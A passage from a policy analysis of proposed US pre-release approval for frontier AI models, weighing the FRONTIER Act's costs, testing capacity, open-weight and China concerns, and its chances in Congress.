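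Under the FRONTIER Act, Harrow could have released the model on the first day. Its verifier might have found the faulty filter and recommended a repair in the next six-monthly report, or sooner if it was monitoring closely. Harrow would probably have agreed, because refusing would look terrible in a later lawsuit, but people could have exploited the weakness in the meantime.

### Delay and protection for incumbents

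Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who favour light regulation, set out the main objections in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). They argue that approval would slow useful technology, as it has slowed drugs, and protect large companies from newcomers that can't afford it. They would rather use existing laws to deal with harms as they appear.

Delay is a serious drawback of review before release. If a developer replaces its best model every six months, a 75-day review takes up about 40 percent of the time that model would have been its best. Patients may wait longer for medical discoveries, and security teams for tools that find flaws in their software. A fixed deadline would help, as would letting testers start while the developer is still finishing the model. But a regulator embarrassed by approving a dangerous model will want more time to review the next one,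 as the FDA did with drugs.

Whether an approval requirement would keep out newcomers depends on who needs approval. The FRONTIER Act treats a developer as large only after it has spent $1 billion. A fee like the FDA's $4.3 million would be 0.4 percent of that, so it would hardly keep out any developer of that size. The same fee could ruin a start-up that adapts someone else's model, so Congress should exempt such start-ups unless they remove the model's safeguards. Repeated reviews would still favour companies with big legal departments.

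Chilson and Thierer's alternative is weakest for the dangers that approval is meant to prevent. A court can order a company to compensate someone for bad medical advice, but no company could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic. This seems to justify requiring approval for a small number of very capable models, but not for AI in general.

### Who would do the testing?

The Institute for Security and Technology observes that the testing requirement in OpenAI's plan would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow. If officials can't finish the tests, the requirement would either protect nobody or delay every model's release.

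If developers submitted 30 models a year and each needed ten testers for three months, the agency would need 75 full-time testers. At $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $37.5 million a year, plus computing. Thirty fees of $4.3 million each would raise $129 million, so money should not be the main obstacle if the agency can charge for reviews. But the FRONTIER Act's fees would cover only the cost of registration, so Congress would have to fund the supervision of verifiers every year.

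Pay is more difficult because most federal employees can't earn a salary above about $200,000, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. In 2016 Congress let the FDA pay some scientists up to the president's salary of $400,000, and an AI agency would need at least that. It would still lose people to the companies it regulates, as the FDA does.

Private verifiers could pay more, but hardly any exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* therefore proposes that the government do the checking at first and gradually hand over the work if a good private market develops. This is more realistic than the FRONTIER Act. The act would require very large developers to hire a verifier starting a year after the under secretary first licenses one that can take on a client, so the duty would never begin if no firm qualified.

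### Open weights and China

Approval before release matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When Commerce restricted Fable 5, Anthropic could switch it off because it ran on servers Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, thousands of people might have kept copies. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, but not an unconnected person abroad who already had a copy.

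A strict rule that applied only to American developers could also push American users towards Chinese open-weight models, which could be released without waiting for approval. Congress could instead require approval for any frontier model that a company sells or hosts in the United States, wherever it was trained. This would cover cloud providers and most businesses, but not individuals with enough computing power to run the models themselves.

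Trump's fear of losing America's lead is reasonable up to a point. Delaying public release loses a developer revenue and users, but it doesn't have to slow research if the developer can keep using the model internally. Requiring approval before training or internal use would shrink the lead more, so it needs stronger evidence of danger to justify it. China has itself required security assessments and registration for many public chatbots since 2023, largely to control political content, and WilmerHale describes the June order as much less prescriptive than the Chinese system. Requiring American developers to secure their model weights would help protect the lead, because a competitor that steals a model can close the gap without developing its own.

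### Getting a bill past Congress and the president

The FRONTIER Act, like every other pending bill, will expire if it has not become law by early January 2027. It has three sponsors from each party and was referred to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democratic sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September and new rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

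Democrats will then control both houses. Axios predicted in June that if they won the House, they would probably start from their own party's framework instead of Trahan's agreement with Obernolte. They may want stronger duties and less preemption. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican support unless they hold 60 seats. Trump can also veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

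Industry lobbying will also matter, although companies disagree about what they want. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light rules, began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November elections. Anthropic wants a statutory power to block dangerous releases, while Sacks has dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". Sacks may be right that the plan would benefit Anthropic, but it would not necessarily harm the public.

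Trump has reason to negotiate because he wants a national standard to replace state laws but can't create one by executive order, and his own officials have concluded that some models are too dangerous to release freely. Democrats could offer limited preemption in return for compulsory testing and a properly defined emergency power. A full approval system looks much less likely while he is president, because he signed a clause against licensing in June. A serious accident could change that quickly, as accidents did for drug regulation in 1938 and 1962.
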